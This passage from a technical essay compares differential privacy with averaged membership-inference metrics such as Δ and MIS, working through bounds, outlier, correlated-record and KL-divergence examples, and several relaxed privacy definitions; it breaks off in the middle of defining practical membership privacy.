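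Yeom and colleagues' advantage, TPR − FPR, is the height of one point on the ROC curve above the diagonal of blind guessing. It is measured for one attack at one threshold and averaged over datasets and targets. Accuracy in the balanced game is one half plus half the advantage, so it carries the same information. Δ is the largest advantage any attack can reach. Ghazi and Issa describe this maximum geometrically, as a total variation that depends only on where a line of slope −1 touches the curve that plots the two error rates against each other.

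The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is an average over thresholds. It is the mean true positive rate when the false positive rate runs evenly from 0 to 1, and it also equals the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, with ties counting half. For the two-person sum, the best attack's curve joins these points:

| Rule for a target with a 1 | FPR | TPR | TPR − FPR |
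|---|---|---|---|
| Never answer "in" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "In" if the sum is 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "In" if the sum is 1 or 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always answer "in" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AUC is 0.6875 and the maximum advantage is 0.25. Neither number determines the other. With a maximum advantage of 0.25, the AUC can be between 0.625 and about 0.72, depending on the shape of the ROC curve away from the point of maximum advantage.

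Both numbers depend on thresholds that few attackers would use. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore bound the advantage separately at each false positive rate. For a mechanism with ε = 1 and δ = 0, their bound is 0.017 at a false positive rate of 1% and reaches its maximum, 0.462, at 27%. An attack that wrongly labels more than a quarter of all non-members as members is of little use to an insurer looking for a few patients in a large city, yet the overall bound on advantage is the value at that rate. For this reason, some evaluations report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

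The metrics differ in which of these quantities they average:

| Number | Other records | Target | Threshold or output set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one attack | Average | Average | Fixed by the attacker |
| Yeom and colleagues' advantage | Average | Average | Fixed by the attacker |
| AUC of one attack | Average | Average | Average over false positive rates |
| Δ, or 1 − MIS | Average | Average | Best for each target |
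| Differential privacy | Worst | Worst | Worst |

A low accuracy, advantage or AUC may simply reflect a weak attack. Only Δ and differential privacy cover attacks that nobody has tried.

### When the average is as bad as the worst case

An averaged metric shows low leakage only if most datasets and most targets are safe. Aubinais and colleagues give an ordinary example in which none are safe. A researcher fits a linear regression by least squares, using more parameters than records, and the outcomes include continuous random noise. The fitted model passes exactly through every training record, so its error is 0 on each member, while a fresh record has an error of exactly 0 with probability 0. An attacker who answers "in" when the error is 0 is always right, so Δ is 1 and the MIS is 0, whatever the population looks like.

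The same attack works approximately on any model that fits its training data very closely. Suppose that a share 1 − α of training records have an error of at most t. In the balanced case, the paper shows that

MIS ≤ α + P(a fresh record has an error of at most t).

The team tested this by training a neural network with a hidden layer of 4,096 units on 1,000 artificial records, each with 10 features and a noisy outcome. After 2,500 training steps, the error was below 0.000001 on all the training records and on almost none of the fresh ones, so a threshold at that value separates the two groups nearly perfectly. An attacker would have to find this threshold, which would have worked only after about 2,000 steps, and an outsider usually doesn't know how long the training lasted. Δ doesn't reflect this difficulty because it is defined for the best attack.

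Adding data reverses the result for linear regression. With a fixed number of parameters, the MIS stays at 0 until there are more records than parameters, then approaches 1 as the dataset grows. Averaged metrics therefore distinguish a model that exposes almost everyone from one that exposes almost no one, although both are deterministic and so neither satisfies differential privacy.

### What differential privacy implies for Δ

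A mechanism that satisfies differential privacy has a ceiling on its Δ for every population. Let the target be z. The differential privacy inequality holds for each replacement of z and each choice of the other records, so it also holds on average over independent draws of them:

P(θ ∈ S | z₁ = z) ≤ e^ε · P(θ ∈ S) + δ.

Subtracting P(θ ∈ S) from both sides leaves at most (e^ε − 1) · P(θ ∈ S) + δ on the right. Since a probability is at most 1, Aubinais and colleagues conclude that Δ ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ. Yeom and colleagues had proved the same bound for δ = 0. The bound exceeds 1 once ε passes 0.69, so it rules out nothing beyond that point. It is loose because the last step replaces P(θ ∈ S) with 1. That probability equals 1 only if S contains practically every output, and an attacker who answers "in" on every output has no advantage.

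Humphries and colleagues got a better bound by using the inequality in both directions, since the attacker can mistake D for D′ as well as D′ for D:

FPR + e^ε · (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ,
(1 − TPR) + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

Adding the two lines and solving for TPR − FPR gives

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

With δ = 0, the right-hand side is tanh(ε/2), the hyperbolic tangent of ε/2, which rises from 0 towards 1 as ε grows. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the same upper bound on the total variation distance between the outputs on two neighbouring datasets. Humphries and colleagues proved that the bound also holds in Yeom and colleagues' game. In *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022), Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues compared it with earlier bounds and knew of none tighter.

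For the averaged game, with δ = 0 and neighbours that differ by replacement, a lower ceiling holds. Fix one output θ, and for each possible target z let

r(z) = p(θ | z₁ = z)/p(θ),

where p is a probability, or a density if the outputs are continuous. The ceiling follows in four steps:

1. The mean of r(z) over the population is 1, because p(θ) is itself the average of p(θ | z₁ = z) over z.
2. The largest value of r is at most e^ε times the smallest. Exchanging one target for another replaces a single record, which changes the probability of θ by a factor of at most e^ε for any choice of the other records, and so also on average over them.
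3. The output θ contributes to Δ in proportion to the mean amount by which r exceeds 1. If r lies between a and a·e^ε, this excess is greatest when r takes only those two values. The requirement that the mean be 1 fixes how often it takes each, and the excess comes to (1 − a)(a·e^ε − 1)/(a(e^ε − 1)).
4. This expression is largest at a = e^(−ε/2), where it equals (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1) = tanh(ε/4).

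Since no output contributes more than that, Δ ≤ tanh(ε/4).

A mechanism can come arbitrarily close to the ceiling by publishing "present" or "absent" for every resident of a large city, according to whether the resident is in the dataset. Each answer is true with probability e^(ε/2)/(1 + e^(ε/2)). Replacing one record changes the true answer for two residents, the one removed and the one added. Each change can contribute a factor of e^(ε/2), so the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with ε. The attacker only has to look up the target's answer. If the city is far larger than the dataset, a fresh draw is almost never a member, so the advantage is the probability of a true answer minus that of a false one, which is tanh(ε/4).

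| ε | e^ε − 1 | tanh(ε/2): attacker knows all other records and both candidates | tanh(ε/4): ceiling on Δ | Best accuracy at that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 51.2% |
| 1 | 1.718 | 0.462 | 0.245 | 62.2% |
| 8 | 2,980 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 98.2% |

For small ε, averaging over the data halves the ceiling on Δ. At ε = 8 it makes almost no difference, and an attacker who knows only the population could be right 98% of the time without violating the guarantee. Real mechanisms may be far below their ceilings. For example, the hospital's smoking count, with ε = 1, has a Δ of 0.010, compared with a ceiling of 0.245.

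The table conflicts with a statement in Aubinais and colleagues' appendix. Citing a remark by Ghazi and Issa, they write that the largest Δ of any (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure is exactly δ + (1 − δ) · tanh(ε/2). This formula is Humphries and colleagues' bound in another form, and it is a valid upper bound. But Ghazi and Issa take the maximum over pairs of neighbouring datasets and do not average over data. When δ = 0 and neighbours differ by replacement, which is how the appendix defines them for datasets of equal size, no procedure has a Δ above tanh(ε/4). At ε = 1, the stated maximum is nearly twice the true one.

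For δ = 0, the formula would be right if neighbours differed by the addition or removal of a record. The privacy loss from replacing a record could then be as large as 2ε, so the upper bound on Δ would become tanh(2ε/4) = tanh(ε/2), which the list of residents can reach by using all of ε for each answer. This also explains why Thudi and colleagues found the bound tight, since in their game a record is either included in the dataset or left out without being replaced. Anyone who converts a published ε into a membership risk therefore needs to know which kind of neighbour it refers to.

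### When the records depend on one another

All these ceilings on Δ assume that the records are independent draws, but real datasets often contain correlated records, such as those of relatives or patients from one region. Suppose that everyone in one village carries a gene variant and nobody in a second village does. Researchers toss a coin to choose a village, sample 1,000 of its residents, and publish the number of carriers with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The result is close to 1,000 or close to 0. The attacker is given either a member or a random resident of either village, and answers "in" if that person's carrier status fits the published number. This correctly identifies every member and misclassifies half of the non-members, for an advantage of 0.5, compared with a ceiling of 0.025 for independent records at this ε.

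The derivation fails at its second step because exchanging a carrier for a non-carrier as the target now also changes what the attacker should expect of the other 999 records. Getting from one case to the other takes n replacements, so the factor is e^(nε), here e^100. Humphries and colleagues use the same kind of extreme case, a dataset of n identical records, to show that no bound independent of n holds in general.

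In 2020 they tested how much this matters for trained models by splitting real data, such as US census records, into members and non-members that differed systematically. In the most extreme version, a clustering algorithm put similar people on the same side. Existing attacks, which made no use of the dependence, then identified members almost perfectly, even though the training was differentially private. The team acknowledged that such a split is artificial. It also makes the game unfair, because an attacker who knows how the two groups differ could guess membership without seeing the model.

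They therefore designed a second test in which the target has the same distribution whether or not it is a member. They defined 20 artificial subpopulations with the same features but a different labelling of them, chose one at random, and drew all 10,000 training records from it. A network trained on these records learns that subpopulation's labels and makes large errors on most people from the others. An attack using only the model's error reached an advantage of about 0.9, well above the bound for independent records. The model's accuracy may not warn the publisher of this risk. When the researchers selected members by education level and then deleted the education column, the model was about equally accurate on its training data and on test data from the same group.

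Humphries and colleagues stress that none of this is a flaw in differential privacy. The attacker learns which village the researchers visited and infers the secret from that. As in the example of Alice, the smoker, the target's own record does not reveal it, because the count would have been nearly the same if the target had stayed at home and a neighbour had taken part. The harm is still the same for a participant whose insurer makes that inference. More noise could restore the ceiling, but if all n records depend on one another, the publisher would have to cut ε by a factor of n, which would leave hardly any useful information in the output.

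The ceiling of tanh(ε/2) can hold even when records depend on one another, provided their selection is random. Thudi and colleagues start from a fixed pool of people and decide at random, separately for each person, whether to include them in the dataset. However alike two people are, the presence of one does not make the other's more or less likely, so the ceiling holds for neighbours that differ by addition or removal. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) likewise defines membership relative to a parent dataset, whose records may depend on one another. A statistical office comes close to this condition if it surveys a random sample of households and treats each household as one record. A hospital does not, because its patients come from the surrounding neighbourhoods and often from the same families.

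## How far can an outlier move each number?

The upper bounds on Δ depend on the records being independent, and so does another claim about the averaged metric. Aubinais and colleagues write, without proof, that pathological datasets "influence negligibly" its value because it integrates over all possible datasets. This is true, and easy to make precise, if those datasets have a small total probability. It does not extend to improbable records, because most datasets may contain at least one.

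### Datasets that are rare taken together

Suppose two procedures behave identically on every dataset outside some collection R, and a randomly drawn dataset falls in R with probability p. Then their values of Δ differ by at most 2p.

If both procedures run on the same random dataset with the same internal coin tosses, their outputs can differ only when the dataset is in R. The probability of any event involving the output and the target therefore differs between the procedures by at most p. An attack's true positive rate and false positive rate are both such probabilities, so the difference between them changes by at most 2p. Since this holds for every attack, the largest difference any attack achieves also changes by at most 2p.

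The factor of 2 is necessary. Let the dataset hold a single record, and let a share p of the population have some rare disease. One procedure always publishes a blank page, so its Δ is 0. The other publishes "rare" if the record shows the disease and a blank page otherwise. If the target has the disease, including them in the data raises the probability of "rare" from p to 1, a distance of 1 − p. Including any other target lowers it from p to 0, a distance of p. The average over targets is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which is almost 2p when p is small.

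An outlier can raise ε without limit. A hospital system that publishes a blank page whatever the data has ε = 0 and Δ = 0. Suppose it is changed to publish the full patient list on a collection of datasets with a total probability of one in a million. Δ is then at most 0.000002, and the best attacker is right at most 50.0001% of the time. But for a dataset in the collection and a neighbour outside it, the system publishes the first dataset's patient list with probability 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so no finite ε holds with any δ below 1.

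The parameter δ does not help here, because it covers only improbable events that come from the algorithm's own coin tosses. A δ of 0.001 was enough to allow for the hospital system that leaked a record in one run out of 1,000, but here the leak depends on the dataset. A hospital that happens to hold one of the bad datasets publishes every record with certainty, and its Δ is still 0.000002, because Δ measures the risk before the hospital collects any data.

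### The average of 100 numbers

Suppose a mechanism publishes the exact average of n = 100 independent values from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). For an attacker who knows only the population, this average is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n = 0.1. If the data include a target whose value is z, the centre moves to z/n and the standard deviation shrinks by half a percent, which is too little to matter here.

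The two bell curves cross halfway between their centres. The best attacker answers "in" when the published average lies on the target's side of that point, which gives a total variation distance of

TV ≈ 2Φ(|z|/(2√n)) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. For an ordinary z this is close to |z|/√(2πn). The mean of |z| over the population is √(2/π), and multiplying the two gives

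Δ ≈ 1/(π√n) ≈ 0.032.

The best attacker is therefore right 51.6% of the time. Individual targets can be far from that average:

| Target's value z | Share of the population at least this far from 0 | Best TPR − FPR | Best TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.04 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.12 | 2.1% |
| 10 | below 10⁻²² | 0.38 | 9.2% |
| 50 | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 0.99 | 99.6% |

A person with a value of 50 would be almost completely exposed, but this population will never include such a person, so the last row contributes nothing to Δ.

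Suppose instead that one person in 10,000 does have a value of 50. The framework allows such outliers, since Aubinais and colleagues make no assumption about the population and suggest treating it as a mixture of ordinary and outlying records. The attacker can infer these people's membership nearly every time, but they add only about 0.0001 × 0.99 to Δ, so the published value is still 0.032 to three decimal places.

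Azize and Basu (2024), in *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others*, object to averaging over targets for this reason, saying that it "obfuscates" the differences between them. They keep the target fixed throughout the game and derive a formula for averages of many attributes at once. They assume that the attributes are independent. A target's exposure then depends on a single score, m, which is the squared distance of its record from the population mean, measured in standard deviations of each attribute, summed over the attributes and divided by n. The best advantage is Φ(√m/2) − Φ(−√m/2). With one attribute, m is z²/n, which gives the formula above.

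With d attributes, the average of m over the population is d/n. At 100 attributes and 100 people, a typical target has m = 1, and the attacker's best advantage is 0.38. For a record twice as far out, m = 4 and the best advantage is 0.68. At 10,000 attributes, a typical target has m = 100 and the attacker almost never errs, as in the survey of 10,000 yes/no questions. Outliers are then no more exposed than anyone else, and Δ is close to 1.

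Deleting the outliers before publishing leaves other people exposed, because the remaining data has a smaller spread and the people who were next furthest out now lie more standard deviations from the mean. If the deletion halves the standard deviation, m quadruples for everyone who stays at the same distance from the centre. Azize and Basu use this to explain why, in experiments on trained models, removing the most exposed records exposed a new set of records.

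### What noise does without a limit on the data

The exact average has a small Δ, but it does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, and neither does any other non-constant deterministic procedure (Aubinais et al., Lemma 33).

Their Lemma 34 covers a randomized procedure that adds normally distributed noise of any fixed size to a function of an average. If records can take any value and the function can reach any value, the procedure is not (ε, δ)-differentially private for any finite ε and any δ below 1.

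For example, suppose we publish the average of the 100 numbers plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One dataset consists of 100 zeros, and its neighbour has one zero replaced by 1,000. The average moves from 0 to 10, which is 100 standard deviations of the noise. The published number is below 5 with probability almost 1 on the first dataset and almost 0 on the second, so δ has to be almost 1 whatever ε is. A larger replacement pushes δ even closer to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of a million would fail in the same way, because the replacement could be ten billion.

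The noise lowers Δ from 0.032 to 0.023. It does much less for an outlier who is present, as the best advantage against a target with a value of 50 falls only from 0.99 to 0.92.

Aubinais and colleagues conclude from these lemmas that in such cases differential privacy gives no relevant information and MIS does. This is right for someone measuring an existing release, because a harmless average and the publication of the raw data both have no finite ε. The lemmas support the conclusion much less for a publisher who is still choosing a release, because adding noise takes the release outside Lemma 33, and limiting the values as well takes it outside Lemma 34.

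To limit, or clip, the values at a number C means replacing anything above C by C and anything below −C by −C. Exchanging one record then changes the average by at most 2C/n. Laplace noise of scale 2C/(nε) gives ε-differential privacy. With n = 100 and ε = 1, a limit of 50 requires noise of scale 1, and a limit of 3 requires noise of scale 0.06:

| Release | ε | Typical error as an estimate of the population mean | Δ | Best TPR − FPR against a value of 50 |
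|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average | none | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.99 |
| Clipped at 50, noise scale 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| Clipped at 3, noise scale 0.06 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

The limit of 50 makes the release almost useless. Its error is 14 times that of the exact average, and all of the extra error comes from protecting people who are not in this population. A limit of 3 alters about one record in 370 and increases the error by only a third. It also better protects a person with a value of 50, because the mechanism counts that value as 3.

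The two clipped releases have the same ε, but Δ is about seven times as large for the second. Two random people's values differ by about 1.1 on average, so replacing one person with the other changes the 100-person average by about 0.011. That is about a fifth of the largest possible change with a clipping limit of 3, and about a hundredth with a limit of 50.

A publisher must set the limit without looking at the records, or use some of the privacy budget to estimate it. If the limit were set at the largest value in the data, the size of the noise would reveal that value. A publisher who knows little about the population may therefore have to choose between a high limit, which makes the answer noisier, and a low one, which risks distorting the average.

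### A rare record in an ordinary dataset

The bound of 2p depends on the probability of datasets, and datasets that contain a rare type of record can be common. If one record in 1,000 is of some unusual type, a dataset of 1,000 records contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 63%. The bound is then about 1.26, which is more than 1 and so rules out nothing.

What happens to Δ then depends on what the mechanism does with the unusual record. Suppose that it publishes only whether a record of the unusual type, which has frequency q, is present in the data. There are two kinds of target:

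- For a target of the unusual type, the answer is certain to be "present" if the target is in the data. Otherwise it is "absent" with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and this is the distance.
- For any other target, membership takes up one place that the unusual type might have filled. The probability of "absent" rises from (1 − q)ⁿ to (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, a distance of q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

Weighting these by q and 1 − q gives

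Δ = q(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − q) · q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = 2q(1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, Δ is 0.0007, and the best attacker is right 50.04% of the time. No other frequency gives a noticeably larger Δ for a dataset of this size, because few targets belong to a rarer type, and the answer for a more common type is nearly always "present".

If the unusual type is a single person, and the record describes them so exactly that it fits nobody else, the mechanism publishes that person's membership outright. Even so, the distance for this target is only 0.37 rather than 1, because in 63% of the rounds in which the fresh draw is this person, the dataset already contains the same record. The game still counts that draw as a non-member, as it did in the two-person sum. The number is therefore small both because few targets are this person and because the game scores some correct identifications as wrong.

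The same calculation applies to the maximum of n records that are each 0 or 1, because the maximum is 1 exactly when at least one record is 1. Aubinais and colleagues use this example to show that Δ can shrink much faster than 1/√n as n grows. The fast decline comes from datasets large enough that the maximum is almost certainly 1. With q = 0.001, Δ falls by only 0.1% with each additional record, so it takes about 700 records to halve.

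A rare record can also expose everyone else in the file. Suppose a program checks a file of 1,000 detailed patient records and publishes "no errors" unless it finds an impossible age such as 999, in which case it publishes an error message containing the entire file. In a population without mistyped ages, Δ is 0. If one record in 1,000 in the population has a mistyped age, the program publishes the file 63% of the time. An attacker who then looks for the target's record finds it for nearly every member and almost no non-members, so Δ is about 0.63.

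Outliers that make up 0.1% of records move the averaged metric most of the way from its minimum to its maximum. The program has no finite ε in either population, because the definition of differential privacy covers a file with a mistyped age even if no such file ever occurs. A publisher who measured Δ on carefully cleaned data would conclude that the program was safe.

### When every record is rare

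So far we have assumed that an unusual record is an exception in a fairly uniform population. But in detailed data, such as full medical histories, nearly every record is unusual. Each one adds a little to Δ, and the total can be large.

Aubinais and colleagues' Theorem 14 gives the largest Δ that any procedure can have when there is a list of possible record types, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Let N_k be the number of records of type k in the dataset. In the balanced game, the largest value is

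Δ = ½ · Σ E|N_k/n − p_k|.

A procedure reaches it by publishing the complete table of counts, which reveals the whole dataset except for the order of the records. For a target of type k, a table is N_k/(n·p_k) times as likely if the target is a member as it is in general. The best attacker therefore answers "in" when type k occurs more often than expected. The total variation distance for type k is half the mean absolute difference between that ratio and 1, and averaging over types with weights p_k gives the formula.

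Take 1,000 records and 1,000 equally likely types, so that each type occurs once on average. The counts above the mean balance the zeros below it, which makes E|N_k − 1| twice the probability of a zero, or 2 × 0.368. The formula then gives Δ ≈ 0.37. For other numbers of equally likely types the largest Δ differs widely:

| Equally likely types | Example | Largest Δ with 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
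| 2 | A fair coin | 0.013 |
| 100 | Age in whole years | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | Age and one of ten districts | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | A detailed questionnaire | 0.999 |

The examples only illustrate the effect of the number of types, as real ages and districts are not equally common. For a coin, even publishing all the results hardly helps an attacker, who already knows that there will be about 500 heads. With a million types, a fresh draw almost never matches a record in the data, so an attacker can almost always tell from the published table whether a given record was included.

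Each individual dataset in the last row is extremely improbable. If a tiny probability were enough to make a dataset "pathological", all of them would be pathological, even though together they determine Δ completely. A collection of datasets is negligible only if its total probability is tiny, and a publisher has to assume a population to judge that.

For populations of unequal types, Aubinais and colleagues summarise the diversity of the data by

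C = Σ √(p_k(1 − p_k)).

C is 1 for a fair coin and about 10 for 100 equally likely types. No procedure has a Δ above C/(2√n), so with 100 equally likely types, about 250,000 records are enough to guarantee a Δ of at most 0.01. If every type has an expected count above 1 and n is at least 5, the worst procedure has a Δ of at least 0.29 · C/√n, so the upper bound is at most about 1.7 times the true maximum. With infinitely many types, C may be infinite. The largest Δ still tends to 0 as n grows, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly.

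This suggests protecting people by making their records coarser. Aubinais and colleagues replaced each image in a set of handwritten digits with the nearest of 20, 50 or 100 typical ones before training a neural network. With 1,000 training images and 20 typical ones, the upper bound on Δ was 0.07 and accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 98.9% for the original images. With 100 typical images, the bound was 0.15 and accuracy was 98.6%. These accuracies are surprisingly high for networks trained on so few images and may have been measured on the training data, so the true loss of accuracy could be larger. The bounds follow from the theorem and do not depend on the networks.

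Coarsening protects an outlier only if it groups them with many others. If one person in 10,000 has a type of their own, that type adds 0.01 to C, and with 1,000 records it raises the ceiling on Δ by 0.00016. A table of counts would still show whether anyone of that type was in the data.

### Averages without an upper limit

In all these cases a rare target could add little to Δ because total variation distance never exceeds 1. A rare target can add much more to a metric that averages an unbounded quantity.

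Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, average the privacy loss, which is the log-ratio of an output's probabilities under two datasets that differ in one record. Its supremum is ε, and its mean over the mechanism's randomness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two output distributions. Their metric also averages over a random dataset and a random replacement for one of its records. They argue that the metric is "much less sensitive to outliers" and that a publisher can use it to judge how well a typical person is protected when peculiar datasets make ε meaningless.

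The average of 100 numbers puts this to the test. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, a shift of s in the average gives a KL divergence of s²/(2σ²). Let σ be 0.1, as before. Replacing z by z′ shifts the average by (z − z′)/100, and the mean of (z − z′)² is twice the variance of the population. For standard normal values the metric is therefore 2/(100² × 2 × 0.1²) = 0.01. Now let one person in 10,000 have a value of 1,000. The variance rises from 1 to about 101, and the metric rises by the same factor:

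| Population | On-average KL divergence | Ceiling on Δ that it implies | Actual Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0225 |
| The same, with one person in 10,000 at 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.0226 |

The third column uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. One outlier in 10,000 people accounts for 99% of the KL average and makes the upper bound derived from it nearly useless. This is because exchanging an outlier for an ordinary person, though rare, has a divergence of 5,000. If the outliers had a value of a million, the metric would be about a million, and Δ would still be 0.0226.

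Wang and colleagues' claim holds in comparison with ε, which is infinite for both populations, but not in comparison with Δ. Someone who reads 1.01 as a typical person's loss would be wrong by a factor of 100. One advantage of the sensitivity is that a sudden jump in the KL average would at least alert the publisher that something in the data is very exposed, which Δ would not do.

Outliers can also weaken a guarantee about a bounded metric if its proof relies on an unbounded average. For functions of averages, Aubinais and colleagues' Theorem 13 bounds Δ by a constant divided by √n, plus a smaller term. The constant grows with the third moment, which must be finite. This is the mean cubed distance of a record from the population mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 1.6 for standard normal values, but about 98 if one person in 10,000 instead has a value of 1,000. The bound is then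 far weaker, although Δ has hardly changed.

Mutual information, the average amount that an output reveals about the input, has no fixed upper limit either, but a small value doesn't rule out a very large leak. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) points out that the worst-case loss can still be unlimited. Suppose a mechanism publishes the whole dataset with probability p and nothing otherwise. Its mutual information is p times the entropy of the data, the average number of bits needed to write them down. With 1,000 records of 20 bits each and a p of one in a million, this comes to 0.02 bits, but a run that publishes the dataset reveals all 20,000 bits.

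The reverse also happens, because differential privacy does not keep the total information small. In the randomised-response survey, where a coin toss decides whether each respondent answers truthfully or at random, ε is 1.1. If half the true answers are "yes", each published answer carries about 0.19 bits about the respondent's true answer, and 10,000 answers carry about 1,900 bits. Most of these bits help to estimate how many people in any group a researcher chooses would truthfully say "yes", while each respondent can still plausibly deny their own answer.

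## Which privacy definitions lie between the worst case and the average?

Differential privacy takes the worst case throughout, whereas MIS averages over datasets and targets. Researchers have tried many combinations in between. *Differential Privacy* (2022) counted more than 200 variants and extensions. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) groups them by questions such as how they measure the loss across outputs, which datasets count as neighbours and how much the attacker knows. Eight definitions show the range:

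| Definition | Dataset | Target | Output set | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (DP) | Worst | Worst | Worst, by ratio | Worst: all other records |
| Per-instance DP | The one in hand | One fixed record | Worst, by ratio | Worst: all other records |
| Random DP | All but a share γ of random draws | All but a share γ of random draws | Worst, by ratio | Worst: all other records |
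| Distributional DP | Averaged, for the worst distribution in a class | Worst | Worst, by ratio | The distribution and chosen side information |
| Practical membership privacy (PMP) | Averaged over halves of a list | Worst on the list | Worst, by ratio | The list |
| Membership inference privacy (MIP) | Averaged over halves of a list | Worst on the list | Worst, by difference | The list |
| f-membership inference privacy (f-MIP) | Averaged | Averaged | Worst at each false positive rate | The population |
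| MIS | Averaged | Averaged | Worst, by difference | The population |

A bound on the ratio covers even outputs that almost never appear, whereas a bound on the difference lets a rare output reveal everything.

Random data can weaken a guarantee in two ways. The dataset may be easier to protect than the worst one, or the attacker may not know the other records in it. Per-instance DP and random DP rely only on the dataset being easier to protect, while the definitions below them in the table also rely on the attacker's ignorance. *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model* (Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues, 2023) instead weakens the attacker by withholding the target's record.

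### Easier data, same attacker

*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) applies the DP inequality to one dataset and one target at a time. The privacy loss ε becomes a function of the dataset and the target, and its maximum over all pairs is the usual ε. In the noisy average of 1,000 incomes, exchanging two ordinary incomes had a loss of 0.03, against a maximum of 1. For a count, the per-instance loss is no smaller than the maximum, because one person can change any count by the same amount. In linear regression, the loss for a target grows with how unusual the target's explanatory variables are and with the error that a model fitted without the target makes in predicting the target's outcome. Outliers therefore have larger losses, which an average over targets would hide.

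These numbers are private too, since they depend on the whole dataset. Wang advises data holders to keep them confidential, even from the people they describe, and warns against using them to set the amount of noise. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) shows that telling someone their loss for a particular output can reveal private information. Suppose a hospital publishes a count of 212 with normal noise of standard deviation 10, and a woman who knows that she is not in the data is told that her loss is 0.065. Her loss is the log of the ratio of this output's probability density without her record to its density with her record. If the true count is q and her record would add 1 to it, the loss equals (1 − 2(212 − q))/200. She solves for q and learns that the exact count is 218, which the noise was supposed to hide.

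Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2011), in *Random Differential Privacy*, draw n + 1 records independently from a population. The first n form D, and the last record replaces the nth to form D′. The differential privacy inequality must hold for all output sets with probability at least 1 − γ over this draw. So γ allows for unlikely data, whereas δ allows for unlikely outcomes of the mechanism's own randomness. The hospital system that prints its patient list only on one-in-a-million datasets does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, but it satisfies random DP with ε = 0 and γ = 0.000002.

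The definition is useful for tables with many empty cells. To satisfy DP, a publisher typically adds noise to every cell, so the total error grows with the number of cells, k. Hall and colleagues instead publish empty cells as exact zeros and add noise only to the others. Exchanging one record for another can break the inequality only if one of the two is alone in its cell. At most k of the n + 1 records are alone, so this happens with probability at most 2k/(n + 1), which is below γ if 2k ≤ γn. With 500 cells and γ = 1%, that condition holds for tables of at least 100,000 records.

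The people left unprotected are those who are alone in a cell. If the cell for a rare disease shows anything other than an exact zero, somebody in the data has the disease. Hall and colleagues call their definition a "radical weakening" and do not propose it as a replacement for DP. Their definition still has a simple rule for several releases, in which the ε values and the γ values each add up.

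### An attacker who does not know the other records

*Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) compares a mechanism with a simulator, an algorithm that receives the dataset without the target's record. Under its definition of distributional DP, the publisher names a class of distributions from which the dataset might come. Each distribution also specifies any side information the attacker has. The same simulator must work for every distribution in the class. For every target, every value of the target's record and every output set, the output probabilities of the mechanism and the simulator must satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality in both directions.

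If the class contains every distribution, including those that always give the same dataset, the definition is equivalent to DP. A smaller class can permit releases without noise. Bassily and colleagues prove this for the exact sum of independent values from a bounded range, provided that the density of each value stays above a positive constant throughout that range. The required δ shrinks exponentially with the number of records that the attacker doesn't know. Tables of counts also satisfy the definition without noise if the publisher replaces small counts with zero and the attacker is unsure of the sample size.

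The simulator may use anything that the other records reveal, so inferences from those records about Alice the smoker, or about everyone in the village the researchers visited, do not count as breaches.

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, found a case in which distributional DP permits far too much. Suppose that each record is 0 or 1, that the number of ones in the dataset is always even, and that the attacker has no side information. The mechanism publishes the whole dataset. The simulator receives all the records but one and can work out the missing one, which is 1 if the others contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Its output is identical to the mechanism's, so publishing everybody's record satisfies distributional DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0. The same is true of publishing a payroll whose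 total is fixed and known, since the missing salary can be calculated from the others.

DP rejects this release because replacing one record can give a dataset with an odd number of ones. Aubinais and colleagues would call such a dataset pathological, since the population never produces it, but DP protects people here by taking it into account. A publisher can avoid the flaw by widening the class to include a distribution in which each record is an independent coin toss. The simulator can then only guess the missing record, and the release fails for every δ below ½. The guarantee therefore depends on the publisher's choice of class. According to *Differential Privacy*, definitions that limit the attacker's knowledge were not in practical use in 2022, because nobody could guarantee the limit.

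### Practical membership privacy

Lowy and colleagues' own definition, PMP, starts from a list of 2n candidates, for example the customers of a health insurer. The mechanism runs on a random half of them. The attacker knows the list and the mechanism but not which half was used. For every candidate x and every output set S, PMP requires

P(A(D) ∈ S | x ∈ D) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D) ∈ S | x ∉ D) + δ,

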